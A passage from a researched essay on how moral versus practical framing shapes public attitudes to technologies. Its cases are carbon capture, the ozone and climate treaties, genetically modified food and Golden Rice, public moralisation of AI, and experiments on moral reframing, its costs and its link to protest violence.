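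They expected talk of future emissions, or of a need that depended on other efforts, to remind people that capture could replace emission cuts. Participants rated their support for large-scale use from 1 to 7. The averages were:

| | Nothing about need | Capture is essential | Need depends on emission cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about timing | 4.50 | 4.18 | 4.26 |
| Removes past emissions | 4.25 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
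| Removes future emissions | 4.05 | 4.17 | 4.15 |

The wording made little difference. The highest and lowest groups were about half a point apart, and people who read no framing text were the most supportive. Mentioning future emissions lowered support slightly, as the researchers expected. Calling capture essential also lowered support, though they had expected it to raise it. This happened mainly among people who weren't very worried about climate change, while those who were worried tended to support capture whatever they read.

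The texts also had no significant effect on whether people thought capture would prolong the use of fossil fuels, or on how they divided an imaginary budget between capture and clean energy. On average, people leaned slightly towards clean energy. Participants who expected capture to prolong the use of fossil fuels were more likely to support it, so many people seem to recognise this risk and want the technology anyway.

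The feared effect therefore hardly appears in this study, but all the participants in the main analysis had read about direct air capture, so the results can't show whether learning about it weakens support for emission cuts. *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect* comes closer to testing this. In that experiment, about 340,000 Facebook users saw messages about climate change, some of which discussed carbon removal or solar geoengineering. These messages mostly did not change people's willingness to support a large environmental charity, except when the messenger or the framing was extreme. However, Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found in 2017 that learning about carbon removal can reduce support for policies to cut emissions.

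None of these experiments tested oil companies or finance ministers, who have more to gain from delay than Facebook users do. In 2023, Vicki Hollub, the head of the oil company Occidental, said that direct air capture would give her industry "a license to continue to operate" for decades. Occidental bought a direct air capture company that year. In the 1980s, backers of missile defence likewise hoped that a technical remedy would weaken a moral campaign. The case for moral hazard is much stronger for companies like Occidental than for the public. It supports rules that keep emission targets separate from promises of future capture more than it supports stopping a balloon flight.

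### Why ozone was easier

In September 1987, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in spray cans and refrigerators that were destroying the ozone layer. They later agreed to phase them out completely. CFCs and carbon dioxide are both invisible gases that harm people in other countries and future generations, so campaigners could make much the same moral argument about each. The American government led the negotiations on CFCs but never ratified the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases.

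In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein explained the difference by what each treaty would cost and bring the United States. He used estimates from the Environmental Protection Agency for ozone and from the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for climate, in billions of dollars:

| | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 |
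| Montreal cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto, with other countries | 12 | 325 |
| Kyoto cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 |

Most of the benefit of the ozone treaty came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century. The benefits exceeded the costs by so much that the United States would have gained by acting alone. In May 1987, newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, Reagan's interior secretary, preferred adaptation, in the form of hats, sunglasses and sunscreen, to a treaty. Environmentalists ridiculed him, and this time the cost-benefit analysis supported them.

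Europe's behaviour also supports Sunstein's argument. Britain and France, which had large CFC producers, resisted strong controls to protect the ozone layer but supported Kyoto, while the United States did the reverse. If countries had acted mainly on how strongly they felt about the environment, each should have taken the same side both times.

But the treaty looked so cheap in 1987 partly because people had been worried enough to act before action was cheap. After the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained them, and the government banned most of those cans in 1978. Manufacturers found other propellants. In 1986, DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said it could develop substitutes for other uses in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

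Sunstein's figures for Kyoto are also less solid than those for ozone. They depend on old estimates of the damage from warming, and they count only the benefits to Americans. Someone who thinks Americans have a duty not to flood Bangladesh would say this leaves out the most important part. The moral framing includes harm to people in other countries, which national cost-benefit analysis omits by design. But it asked voters to pay for benefits that would mostly go to other people, and when Rudd asked Australians to do that, fewer were willing each year.

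A week after the Australian Senate first rejected Rudd's emissions trading scheme in 2009, the opposition helped pass his target of getting 20 percent of the country's electricity from renewable sources by 2020. A later government reduced the target but did not abolish it, whereas the carbon price that Gillard introduced in 2012 lasted only two years. About a third of Australian homes now have solar panels. Everyone paid for the subsidies through their electricity bills, where few people noticed the cost, and the households that installed panels got cheaper power.

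## Absolute opposition: genetically modified food and AI

Many Australian voters stopped supporting costly climate action within a few years, but absolute opposition to a technology is supposed to be firmer. Psychologists have studied such opposition in detail for genetically modified (GM) food, a product of the gene splicing that biologists debated at Asilomar, and have recently begun studying it for AI.

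### How surveys detect it

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, asked Americans in the summer of 2013 about genetically engineering plants and animals. Participants agreed or disagreed with four statements, which the researchers adapted from earlier work on values that people refuse to trade:

| Statement, in short | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|
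| I do not oppose this | Whether the person is an opponent at all |
| The law should prohibit it however great the benefits and however minor the risks | Whether consequences matter |
| Allowing some of it is as wrong as allowing twice as much | Whether the amount matters |
| It would be wrong even in a country where everyone accepted it | Whether the rule applies to everybody |

The researchers counted people as absolute opponents if they opposed genetic engineering and agreed with the statement about prohibition. Suppose Anna and Ben both oppose GM maize because they worry about allergies. If tests ruled out allergies, Anna would drop her objection, but Ben would still want a ban, so he is an absolute opponent.

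A survey company recruited 1,022 people who matched the US population in age, gender and income. The researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and another 56 whose answers contradicted each other. Of the remaining 803 people, 515 (64 percent) opposed genetic engineering. Of these, 366 were absolute opponents, which is 71 percent of those opposed and 46 percent of the 803.

Absolute opponents also felt more disgust when they imagined someone eating GM tomatoes, apples, tuna or milk. Their disgust averaged 5.48 on a scale from 1 to 9, against 4.42 for other opponents and 2.62 for supporters. In a separate pilot study, some participants rated ten arguments for GM food, including that it could prevent blindness in poor countries, before answering the questions. In this group, 29 percent were absolute opponents, compared with 35 percent of those who answered the questions first. The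 comparison included only 337 people, so the difference could easily be due to chance, but the study can't rule out a modest effect.

European opposition is stronger. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) reported surveys of 1,599 people in three countries. Slides from a 2019 talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, break the results down further and match the published shares, so the surveys are probably several years older than the paper.

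| | Do not oppose | Oppose, but not absolutely | Oppose absolutely |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 12% | 53% |
| Germany | 17% | 10% | 73% |
| France | 9% | 6% | 85% |

Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, argued that agreeing with one extreme statement does not make someone an absolutist. In their view, people who consider something harmful can't imagine a harmless version of it. Nearly everyone would agree, for example, that the law should prohibit child prostitution however great its benefits, but they would agree because it harms children. Gray and Schein reanalysed the 2013 answers and found that perceived risk predicted support for restrictions far better than disgust did, even among the absolute opponents.

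The original researchers replied that they had never claimed absolute opponents see no harm in GM food, only that such opponents refuse to weigh the harm against benefits. They added that people with strong convictions tend to adjust their beliefs about risk to fit those convictions, which would produce the same statistics.

The data fit both accounts, but the survey records what people say about an imagined case, and they may behave differently in a real one. On the same questions, 72 percent of participants were absolutely opposed to fishing that kills dolphins, yet it seems unlikely that so many Americans check how their tuna was caught. Scott and colleagues note that many packaged foods in the United States contain GM maize or soya, so many opponents probably eat them, perhaps without knowing.

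### Golden Rice

Golden Rice is the hardest case for opponents of GM food, because nonprofit organisations developed it for poor families. The rice contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind.

The Philippines was the first country to allow farmers to grow Golden Rice. The agriculture department issued a permit for commercial planting in July 2021, according to PhilRice, the government institute that developed the local variety. According to ISAAA's *PhilRice Calls for Reversal of Court Decision on Golden Rice*, regulators in the United States and Canada, and the joint food regulator of Australia and New Zealand, had also assessed and approved it. ISAAA promotes GM crops, but the approvals are public record.

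In October 2022, Masipag, a network of farmers and scientists, and Greenpeace Southeast Asia asked the Philippine Supreme Court to stop the planting of Golden Rice and of Bt eggplant, which makes its own insecticide. The Supreme Court passed the case to the Court of Appeals, which revoked the permits on 17 April 2024 and granted a writ of kalikasan, a legal remedy protecting the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The Philippine Daily Inquirer reports that the court modified its ruling that August but upheld the order against both crops. PhilRice appealed to the Supreme Court. In December 2025, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* reported that the Supreme Court was still reviewing the case, that the order remained in force and that government projects to support the two crops had stopped.

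The petitioners had argued about health and the environment, so they were not necessarily absolute opponents. The appeals court objected that there was no "full scientific certainty" about the crops' effects. No amount of testing can produce full certainty, so a court that insists on it will reach the same result as a judge who thinks the technology is simply wrong. The order also made it harder to reduce the uncertainty. It stopped field tests as well as commercial planting until developers had dealt with all safety, health and legal issues, according to Philippine News Agency's *CA issues Writ of Kalikasan vs. Golden Rice, Bt Eggplant*.

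Other GM crops did well in the same country. Manila Bulletin reports that GM maize covers 741,000 hectares, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. In April 2026, regulators approved a different GM rice with extra iron and zinc for commercial planting, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). The same article describes a two-day programme on GM crops that ISAAA and a trade association for seed and pesticide companies ran for members of the judiciary, including representatives of the Supreme Court and the Court of Appeals. Supporters of the crops evidently think judges need better information. Opponents could reasonably object to an industry helping to teach the judges who rule on its products.

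### Europe and gene editing

The European Union has restricted GM crops much more than the United States has. By 2015, eight member countries had banned particular EU-approved crops under a "safeguard clause" that in principle required new evidence of risk. A law passed that year let governments ban cultivation for other reasons, such as farming policy or land use, and more than half of them did so. Europe has still imported large amounts of GM soya for animal feed.

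Gene editing then raised the question of what counts as genetic modification. Breeders can now change a plant's own DNA at a chosen point, often without adding genes from another species. In 2018, the EU's highest court ruled that such plants fell under the GM rules. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed on a new law that would exempt plants from most of those rules if they had only a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. Their seeds would be labeled, but the food would not. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make known insecticides would not qualify, and countries could still ban the cultivation of plants that remained under the GM rules.

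This dividing line reflects people's ideas about what is natural at least as much as it reflects danger. A small edit could in principle make a plant toxic, and a large one could be harmless. Lawmakers seem to have exempted the plants people are least likely to see as unnatural, which may be why a compromise was possible.

England had already loosened its own rules, and campaigners took the government to court. GMWatch, which campaigns against GM crops, reported in *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid* (November 2026) that a court had found the regulations unlawfully made, and that the government had decided within weeks to keep its policy of not requiring labels on gene-edited food. GMWatch's complaint is about consumers' right to know what they are eating, so the food's safety record does not address it.

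### Did the opposition buy any safety?

Absolute opposition to GM food probably did very little good. Scott and colleagues cite scientific bodies, including the World Health Organization and the US National Academy of Sciences, that found GM food no riskier to eat than food from conventional breeding. If those bodies are right, there was little harm for extra rules to prevent. Ordinary safety testing is a separate matter, because regulators would have required some of it without a moral campaign. Its results are part of why scientists are now confident that GM food is safe to eat.

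The opposition benefited Europeans who object to GM crops by giving them more choice. They can mostly avoid having the crops in nearby fields, and labels help them avoid some of the products. The harm is harder to measure, because nobody has grown Golden Rice widely enough to show how much blindness it would prevent, and vitamin supplements can also prevent some of it. Filipino families who might have wanted the rice did not get to choose it.

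Sweden's moral rule about road deaths led to cable barriers because it set an outcome that engineers could work towards. Absolute opponents of GM food object to the technique itself, so a company cannot win them over by developing a safer version. Scientists also cannot win the argument in the usual way, by running another test.

### The moralisation of AI

The psychologist Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello and her colleagues, including Inbar, applied the same approach to AI in a working paper, *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. Its newest version combines four sets of studies.

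According to their summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, the researchers first analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and measured how much moral language appeared in those about AI. The level was slightly higher than for GM food and vaccines, and it rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

They then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6 and 44 percent of participants opposed each use. Most of these opponents said their view would not change even if the AI proved safe and beneficial. They also tended to say that the use would be wrong everywhere, no matter how much or how little it occurred. When asked for reasons, they usually gave practical ones.

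People who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn the others. The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, a statistical method used to look for unobserved causes, and found that a single factor explained them best. They interpret this as a general moral reaction to AI. If people judged each use only by its own effects, such as AI art by its effects on artists and legal AI by its error rate, their views of the different uses should be largely separate.

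Finally, the researchers went back to earlier participants 75 and 573 days after their surveys and gave them a task in which using AI would benefit them. An earlier version of the paper describes it as a grading task. Participants whose moralisation scores were one standard deviation higher, roughly the gap between an average participant and someone who scores higher than five in six, used AI 42 percent less.

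The last result is the strongest, because it measures behaviour long after the survey and shows that people gave something up for their conviction. It does not prove that the moral view caused the refusal, since people who dislike technology companies or have had bad experiences with chatbots might both condemn AI and avoid it. Similarly, the single factor shows that the attitudes go together, but not which came first. A general distrust of AI companies or a habit of choosing the strongest answer could produce the same pattern.

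The researchers regard the practical reasons as cover for a gut feeling. Gray and Schein's criticism applies here too, since people who say that AI harms artists, lawyers' clients and lonely people may sincerely believe it. People often have both moral and practical reasons for the same view. Someone who opposes sweatshops may object to both the injustice and the injuries, without using the injuries as an excuse.

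There is also good evidence that people judge AI by its consequences. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 Americans each rate 12 of 100 ways to use or treat AI. Participants ticked whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a way of reducing accountability. Together, these five qualities very accurately predicted how acceptable participants found each use or treatment on average.

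This need not contradict the single factor, because the two studies compare different things. Eriksson and colleagues explain why people accept one use of AI more than another, while Oldemburgo de Mello's team explains why one person is more hostile to AI than another. Someone who dislikes all AI can still think it worse for a machine to sentence criminals than to schedule meetings. Some of the five qualities, such as dishonesty, are also not consequences in the ordinary sense. A student who hands in an essay written by AI is being dishonest even if nobody loses anything by it.

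### How many Americans see AI as immoral

Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* reports a poll from early 2025 in which 1,000 American adults rated AI from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). About 36 percent chose the immoral side, 25 percent the moral side and 39 percent the middle, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. Only 8 percent called AI extremely immoral. The question was about AI in general, and many people who chose the middle may have thought that a tool can't be moral or immoral, or that it depends on the use.

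News coverage may influence such answers. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) studied 8,924 English-language articles about AI and 4,000 on other subjects, published from January 2022 to September 2024 by 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two language models to write the moral of each story, then compared the keywords. North American stories stressed risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation, while stories from the other regions more often stressed progress and cooperation.

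Much of that difference comes from the way North American journalists write about everything. An estimated 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, against 13 to 15 percent elsewhere, but so were 41 percent of North American articles on other subjects. When Piper and Pearman controlled for an article's general tone, the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions fell from 15 percentage points to 5. North American reporters therefore seem only somewhat more cautious about AI than reporters elsewhere.

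This finding weakens the claim that American headlines show special moral alarm about AI, but it does less to weaken the comparison with GM food and vaccines. All of those headlines came from American media, so a general preference for bad news should have affected coverage of each subject. Piper and Pearman's method also has limits, since the two language models agreed only moderately on which keywords were most common.

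### Objecting to AI and fearing catastrophe

A moral objection to using AI is different from a fear that AI will cause a catastrophe, though people who hold either may call for the same ban. An illustrator may think it wrong to sell pictures from a model trained on other people's work without their permission, and also think that talk of superintelligence is advertising. A researcher who fears that future AI could escape human control may use a chatbot all day without thinking it wrong.

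Different evidence also bears on each objection. The researcher's fear depends on how likely the disaster is, so better tests and safer designs ought to reduce it. The illustrator would object even to a perfectly safe model, so she would have no reason to change her mind if a company announced that its latest system had passed every test for dangerous behaviour.

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether moral opposition to AI strengthens the expectation of disaster, or the reverse. The moralisation study covered uses of AI that included art and companions, and its single factor doesn't show whether people who condemn these uses also expect a disaster. Polls on extinction risk measure a different belief, so a high level of worry in them is not evidence of moral opposition.

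Research on GM food gives some reason to expect that disgust at a technology affects how risky people think it is. Scott and colleagues tested a statistical model in which disgust raised people's estimates of the risks, and the higher estimates raised support for restrictions. The data were consistent with the model, but a survey at a single point in time can't establish whether the disgust came first. Psychologists have found more generally that people who dislike a technology tend to rate its risks higher and its benefits lower, especially when they know little about it. Someone who finds AI art repellent might therefore be quicker to believe that AI could kill everyone.

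Opposition to AI could also plausibly lower people's estimates of catastrophic risk. A person who regards AI as a poor imitation of human work may find it hard to believe that it could outwit humanity. People who refuse to use AI also see less of what it can do, which may make the more dramatic warnings sound absurd. A researcher could test this by changing people's views on one issue, for example with an article about artists' rights, and measuring whether their estimates of catastrophic risk changed.

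People who oppose AI on moral grounds may sign the same petition as AI safety campaigners, but many of them want less AI rather than safer AI. If a government passed rules on testing, they might leave the campaign or attack the campaigners for settling. However, a company can't satisfy them with a reassuring safety report, so they may keep up the pressure after other people have lost interest.

### Is absolute opposition unreasonable?

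Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) argued in *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* that people with moral objections should take part in the debate about how to govern AI. She thought their criticism would have more influence if it was accurate, but did not want them to stop moralising. Michael Inzlicht, her supervisor and a co-author of the working paper, introduced the essay by complaining about people with "strong opinions they sometimes refuse to interrogate".

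A reader objected that the research measured only the public's attitudes, so it could not show whether it is harder to bring critics into the conversation or to make companies put responsibility before profit. The objection is fair, because a large company's refusal to listen affects an artist far more than the artist's refusal to discuss AI affects what the company builds.

In her second essay, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) granted that a principled objection to AI could be reasonable, then asked whether it is, given what people know about AI and about how moralisation works. One of her co-authors had already argued that people should moralise as little as possible and that their moral views should respond to evidence. He pointed out that many populations have condemned homosexuality as an abomination, and that people who follow a rule regardless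 of its consequences have no way to discover that they are wrong.

That objection is serious, but nearly everyone has some rules of this kind. Most people would not want the police to torture suspects even if someone produced figures showing that it reduced crime. There are at least two good reasons for refusing to look at the figures.

One reason to oppose a technology regardless of its promised benefits is that the people promising them may have an interest in the answer. A citizen can't check a company's estimate of how many jobs or cures its AI will produce. If she agrees to drop her objection whenever the benefits look large enough, the company only has to produce a larger estimate. A fixed rule will sometimes be wrong, but it protects her from being talked out of a good position by people who argue better than she does. This protection matters most when she has little information and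 the other side has a lot of money.

Some wrongs don't depend on the total of risks and benefits. If a company uses an illustrator's work without permission, she still has a complaint even if millions of people enjoy the resulting pictures. She might tell a survey that the practice should be illegal however great the benefits, and the researchers would class her as insensitive to consequences. But she may be quite sensitive to evidence, and could withdraw her objection at once if she learned that the artists had agreed and been paid. The survey question mentions only risks and benefits, so it can't distinguish her from someone whom no fact would move.

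Both reasons work best for a rule against a specific act. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of opinion on military AI in nine countries, measured agreement with the principle that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Someone who believes a human should answer for each killing can hold that principle however accurate the weapons are. An army can tell what the rule forbids and can follow it while using AI to plan deliveries or read medical scans.

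A rule against all AI is much harder to defend. AI includes programs that find tumours and programs that imitate dead relatives, and few objections apply equally to both. If the single-factor finding is right, some people object to the whole category, and they would need to explain what is wrong with the tumour program. It also matters whether they want to refuse AI for themselves or forbid it to others. The question about prohibition concerns what the law should forbid to everyone. A person who won't eat Golden Rice bears the consequences of refusing it, whereas a ban passes them on to children who might have needed the vitamin.

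## Experiments on moral and technical messages

The surveys on GM food and AI describe people who already hold a moral view, and they can't show what the same people would think if they had heard the issue framed differently. Historical cases have a similar problem. American voters heard from the freeze campaign, the Catholic bishops and Reagan within a couple of years, and we can't observe what voters would have thought in 1983 without one of them. In an experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different messages. If the groups are large enough, they differ on average only in what they read, so a difference in their answers afterwards should come from the message.

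The drawback of these experiments is that most participants read a paragraph or two online, for a small payment, and answer questions a minute later. They see no opposing arguments, and the effect may be gone by the next day.

Psychologists often report the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure called Cohen's $d$. If $d = 0.2$, the average reader of a message scores higher than about 58 percent of the comparison group, and if $d = 0.8$, higher than about 79 percent.

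### Moral and practical arguments against a technology

In *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022) ran three online experiments with American adults that came close to testing the choice between the two framings. The first was about crime-surveillance technology, and the other two were about algorithms that help companies decide whom to hire.

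Every persuasive message argued against the technology. The moral messages described it as harmful or biased, except for one version in the first experiment that appealed to freedom. The non-moral message described the technology as expensive and inefficient. A control group read only a neutral description. In the first two experiments, participants gave their opinions a week before they read a message and again afterwards.

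The table gives the effect of each message as $d$, compared with the control group:

| | Surveillance (2,151 people) | Hiring (1,590 people) | Hiring, repeated (1,015 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition after the moral message | 0.44 (harm), 0.42 (freedom) | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| Opposition after the non-moral message | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Moral conviction after the moral message | 0.24 (harm), 0.16 (freedom) | 0.22 | 0.55 |
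| Moral conviction after the non-moral message | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

Both kinds of argument were about equally effective at turning people against the technology. But people who read the moral message came to see their opinion more as a matter of right and wrong, while those who read about costs came to see it less that way. That drop could be due to chance in the first experiment, but it was statistically significant in the other two.

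The last experiment also measured willingness to compromise, partly with a game played for real money. Participants chose among six policies that ranged from full use of the hiring algorithm to none. The researchers told them that their partner held the opposite view, and that there would be a deal only if both picked the same policy. A policy closer to the partner's position gave the partner a larger share of the money. People who had read the moral message offered their partners less than the control group did ($d = 0.16$). They were also more willing than the control group to support a mayoral candidate who refused to make concessions ($d = 0.22$).

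The non-moral message didn't make people more flexible, though the researchers had predicted it would. Its readers behaved in the game much like the control group, and it made them more certain of their opinions. The gap between readers of the moral and non-moral messages was only about 0.1, and the researchers tested each set of readers against the control group, not against the other. The evidence that moral messages make people less flexible is therefore fairly good, though the effect is small, and the evidence that practical messages make people more flexible is weak.

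Anger and disgust may explain part of the moral effect. Both were higher after the moral message but not after the non-moral one, and people who felt more disgust tended to hold stronger moral convictions. The non-moral message made people think more about money, and those who thought about it more had weaker convictions. These are correlations, so they suggest a mechanism but don't prove it.

A more serious limit for AI safety is that the non-moral message did not present the bias as an engineering problem. Participants read that the technology was too expensive and didn't work well, which is a reason to reject it. None read that engineers had found the source of the bias and knew how to reduce it. The experiments didn't test such a message, which might lower moral conviction too but might also lower opposition to the technology.

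In *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages* (2019), Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty tested arguments against positions that people already held. Moral arguments worked better on people who saw the issue in moral terms, and non-moral arguments worked better on people who didn't. If this holds for AI, then to change the mind of an engineer who thinks of safety in terms of failure rates, a speaker should talk about failure rates. An illustrator who thinks AI companies have stolen her work would be more open to a moral argument.

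### Appealing to conservative values

Moral reframing involves matching moral arguments to moral audiences and also choosing which moral value to appeal to. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) studied why American liberals care more about the environment than conservatives do. They suspected that campaigners mostly talked about harm and care, which earlier research had found to matter more to liberals, and neglected purity, which mattered more to conservatives. Coders who rated 51 online videos and 232 newspaper opinion pieces found that harm and care was the most common moral theme in both.

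Feinberg and Willer then gave 308 people one of three texts:

- The harm message described the destruction of nature, with pictures of tree stumps, a barren coral reef and land cracked by drought.
- The purity message described contamination, with pictures of smog over a city, a person drinking dirty water and a forest covered in garbage.
- The neutral text was a history of neckties.

Conservatives who read the harm message or the history of neckties supported environmental protection much less than liberals did, but the gap disappeared among those who read the purity message. The gap in support for environmental laws also disappeared, though conservatives still believed less in global warming. Liberals answered much the same whatever they read.

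This became a well-known argument for moral reframing, but the sample was small and leaned left. On a scale from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative), participants averaged 3.06. The "more conservative" people in the main comparison were one standard deviation above that, at about 4.4, barely to the right of the midpoint. The experiment provides little evidence about committed conservatives.

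There were also only about 100 people per message. As a rule of thumb, researchers who want an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference $d$ between two groups need about

$$n \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

people in each group. With 100 people per group, they can reliably detect a difference of 0.4. To detect a difference of 0.16, like the one in the compromise game, they need about 625. A small experiment that does find something therefore tends to exaggerate it, because a small difference would not have shown up at all. Comparing how a message affects liberals and conservatives usually takes even more people.

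Later tests have mostly been disappointing. *Do Environmental Messages Emphasising Binding Morals Promote Conservatives’ Pro-Environmentalism?* tested separate messages about loyalty, authority and purity in a preregistered study of 705 American adults. None of the three narrowed the political gap in people's intentions to conserve more than an ordinary environmental message did.

*Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (2016) reported that patriotic and other conservative language increased conservatives' support for environmental protection. When Voit and colleagues repeated the experiment in two studies in 2026, the language did not close the political gap in attitudes or intentions. *Moral Framing Effects on Environmental Attitudes* (2025), a partial replication in a more collectivist culture, gave more support to the original result for purity, but messages about care and messages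 about sanctity both increased donations. The donation results support using moral appeals in general more than choosing a particular one.

Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *Red, blue, and morally alike*, offer a good explanation for the mixed record. In three experiments with 3,455 people, they asked participants which moral value mattered most to them instead of guessing from their politics. Most liberals and most conservatives chose care and compassion. Climate messages based on a person's top value modestly increased concern and support for climate policy across the political spectrum. Messages based on the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

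If they are right, an advocate who appeals to purity just because the listeners are conservative will often be talking to people who care more about compassion, and may do harm. A speaker can't ask everyone in a crowd for their top value, so appealing to care is the safest choice for a mixed audience. Environmental campaigners were already doing something close to this when Feinberg and Willer criticised them.

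Reframing can also put off the advocate's own side. *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which liberals were less willing to share a cause they supported when the message used conservative values. An AI safety group that described its goals as a defence of national strength, for example, might gain some conservative readers but lose some of the liberals who would have passed the message on.

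### How large the effects are

The largest test of climate messages had people in many countries read or do something short. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, compared eleven such interventions among 59,440 people in 63 countries:

- The best intervention for belief in climate change, which made it seem closer to home, raised belief by 2.3 percent.
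- The best for support of climate policies, which asked people to write a letter to a future generation, raised support by 2.6 percent.
- The best for willingness to share climate information, which provoked negative emotions, raised it by 12.1 percent.
- None increased the effort people put into a tedious task that earned money for planting trees, and several reduced it.

One of the eleven was a moral reframing message that used values such as purity and loyalty, and it did not rank first on any of the measures that improved. The letter came closer to an appeal to duty. In it, participants told a child they knew, who would read it in the future, what they had done to keep the planet habitable. The letter did best on policy support, but by only a few percent, and the participants supplied the moral argument themselves.

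Moral appeals seem to work somewhat better when they ask for a specific act. *Forced to Face the Truth*, by Frohly, Galbiati and colleagues, combined more than 400 studies of moral reminders, such as a line on a tax form encouraging honesty. The average effect was 0.24 on a scale almost identical to Cohen's $d$, but the reminder significantly backfired in 12 percent of the studies. The true average may be lower, since researchers often don't publish experiments that find no effect.

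Moral appeals about policy work less reliably. *Moral Foundational Framing and Its Impact on Attitudes and Behaviours* tested moral messages in favour of refugees. The messages increased support for a candidate who favoured refugees but did not change people's concern about the number of refugees, their views on refugee policy or their behaviour.

Moral language has a clearer advantage in spreading a message. Brady (2025) and his co-authors combined 27 studies, covering about 4.8 million observations, and found that a message was 12 percent more likely to be shared for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. The messages were mostly posts that people hadn't written for a study, so the ones with more moral words may also have been about more exciting subjects. People also tend to share messages they already agree with, so a post can spread widely without persuading anyone.

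A message that moved even 2.6 percent of voters could decide a close referendum. But campaigns can rarely reach every voter without a reply from opponents, who can use the same techniques.

### What moral language can cost the speaker

Someone who makes a moral argument takes on a commitment that is hard to drop. Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017), in *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, ran 15 studies with a total of 5,552 people. Participants read about leaders who had changed their minds after taking either a moral or a practical position. They judged those whose original position was moral to be more hypocritical, less effective and less worthy of support. Even participants who fully agreed with the new position judged them this way.

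Excuses helped only a little. Leaders who said that a personal experience had transformed them, or who blamed outside circumstances, seemed somewhat braver but just as hypocritical. Rudd used the second excuse when he postponed his climate scheme, blaming the opposition and slow progress abroad.

For AI safety researchers, the size of this drawback depends on how likely they are to change their minds. The biologists of 1975 had tied their rules to an estimate of risk, so NIH could relax the rules without anyone breaking a promise. A researcher who has said that it is wrong to build a certain kind of system will have more trouble announcing that new tests have made it acceptable. This can be an advantage, though, if the audience wants to know that a company will keep its promise even when profits fall.

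Do-gooder derogation, or putting people down for their moral behaviour, can make the messenger unpopular before anyone has considered the argument. In Minson and Monin's first study, meat eaters chose more negative words for vegetarians the more they expected vegetarians to see themselves as morally superior. To test whether expecting to be judged causes the dislike, the second study had some meat eaters think about how vegetarians would judge their morals before rating vegetarians. They gave less favourable ratings than meat eaters who rated vegetarians before the subject came up. This suggests that people put down moral minorities partly in self-defence. Vegetarians didn't have to criticise anyone to get this reaction, so a researcher who quietly refuses to work on a dangerous project might get it too, though nobody has shown that the effect is as strong among colleagues as among strangers.

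Täuber, van Zomeren and Kutlaca (2015) made a broader version of this argument about climate change in *Should the Moral Core of Climate Issues Be Emphasized or Downplayed in Public Discourse?* They called moral communication a double-edged sword. People want to see themselves and their group as moral, so calling climate change a moral issue can motivate them to act. It can also imply that they have been behaving badly, and some will respond by denying the problem or attacking the messenger. The paper reviews earlier research and doesn't test climate messages. It gives good reason to expect trouble from a message that accuses its own audience, such as one telling AI engineers that they are doing wrong, but weaker reason to avoid telling the public that a company is doing wrong.

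Not every study finds these side effects. *Green and good* (2025) tested whether climate messages that matched people's moral values made them think worse of people on the other side, and found no evidence that they did. Messages did seem less effective to people when they didn't match their values.

### Moralisation and violence

Moral conviction also makes some people more willing to accept violence. *Moralization in Social Networks and the Emergence of Violence during Protests* (2018), by Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues, first examines the 2015 Baltimore protests that followed the death of Freddie Gray, a Black man whom police had injured in custody. Twitter posts about the protests contained more moral language on days when the protests turned violent, and the number of moral posts in one hour predicted the number of arrests in later hours.

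The link between moral posts and arrests at protests could have several causes. People may have posted in moral terms because they expected trouble, and the number of arrests depends on police decisions as well as on what protesters do. The researchers therefore also ran experiments in which they asked people about a protest and the issue behind it. Participants who saw the issue as a moral one were more likely to find violence at the protest acceptable. The effect was stronger when they believed that others shared their view, so a strong moral view may be less worrying in someone who thinks few others share it.

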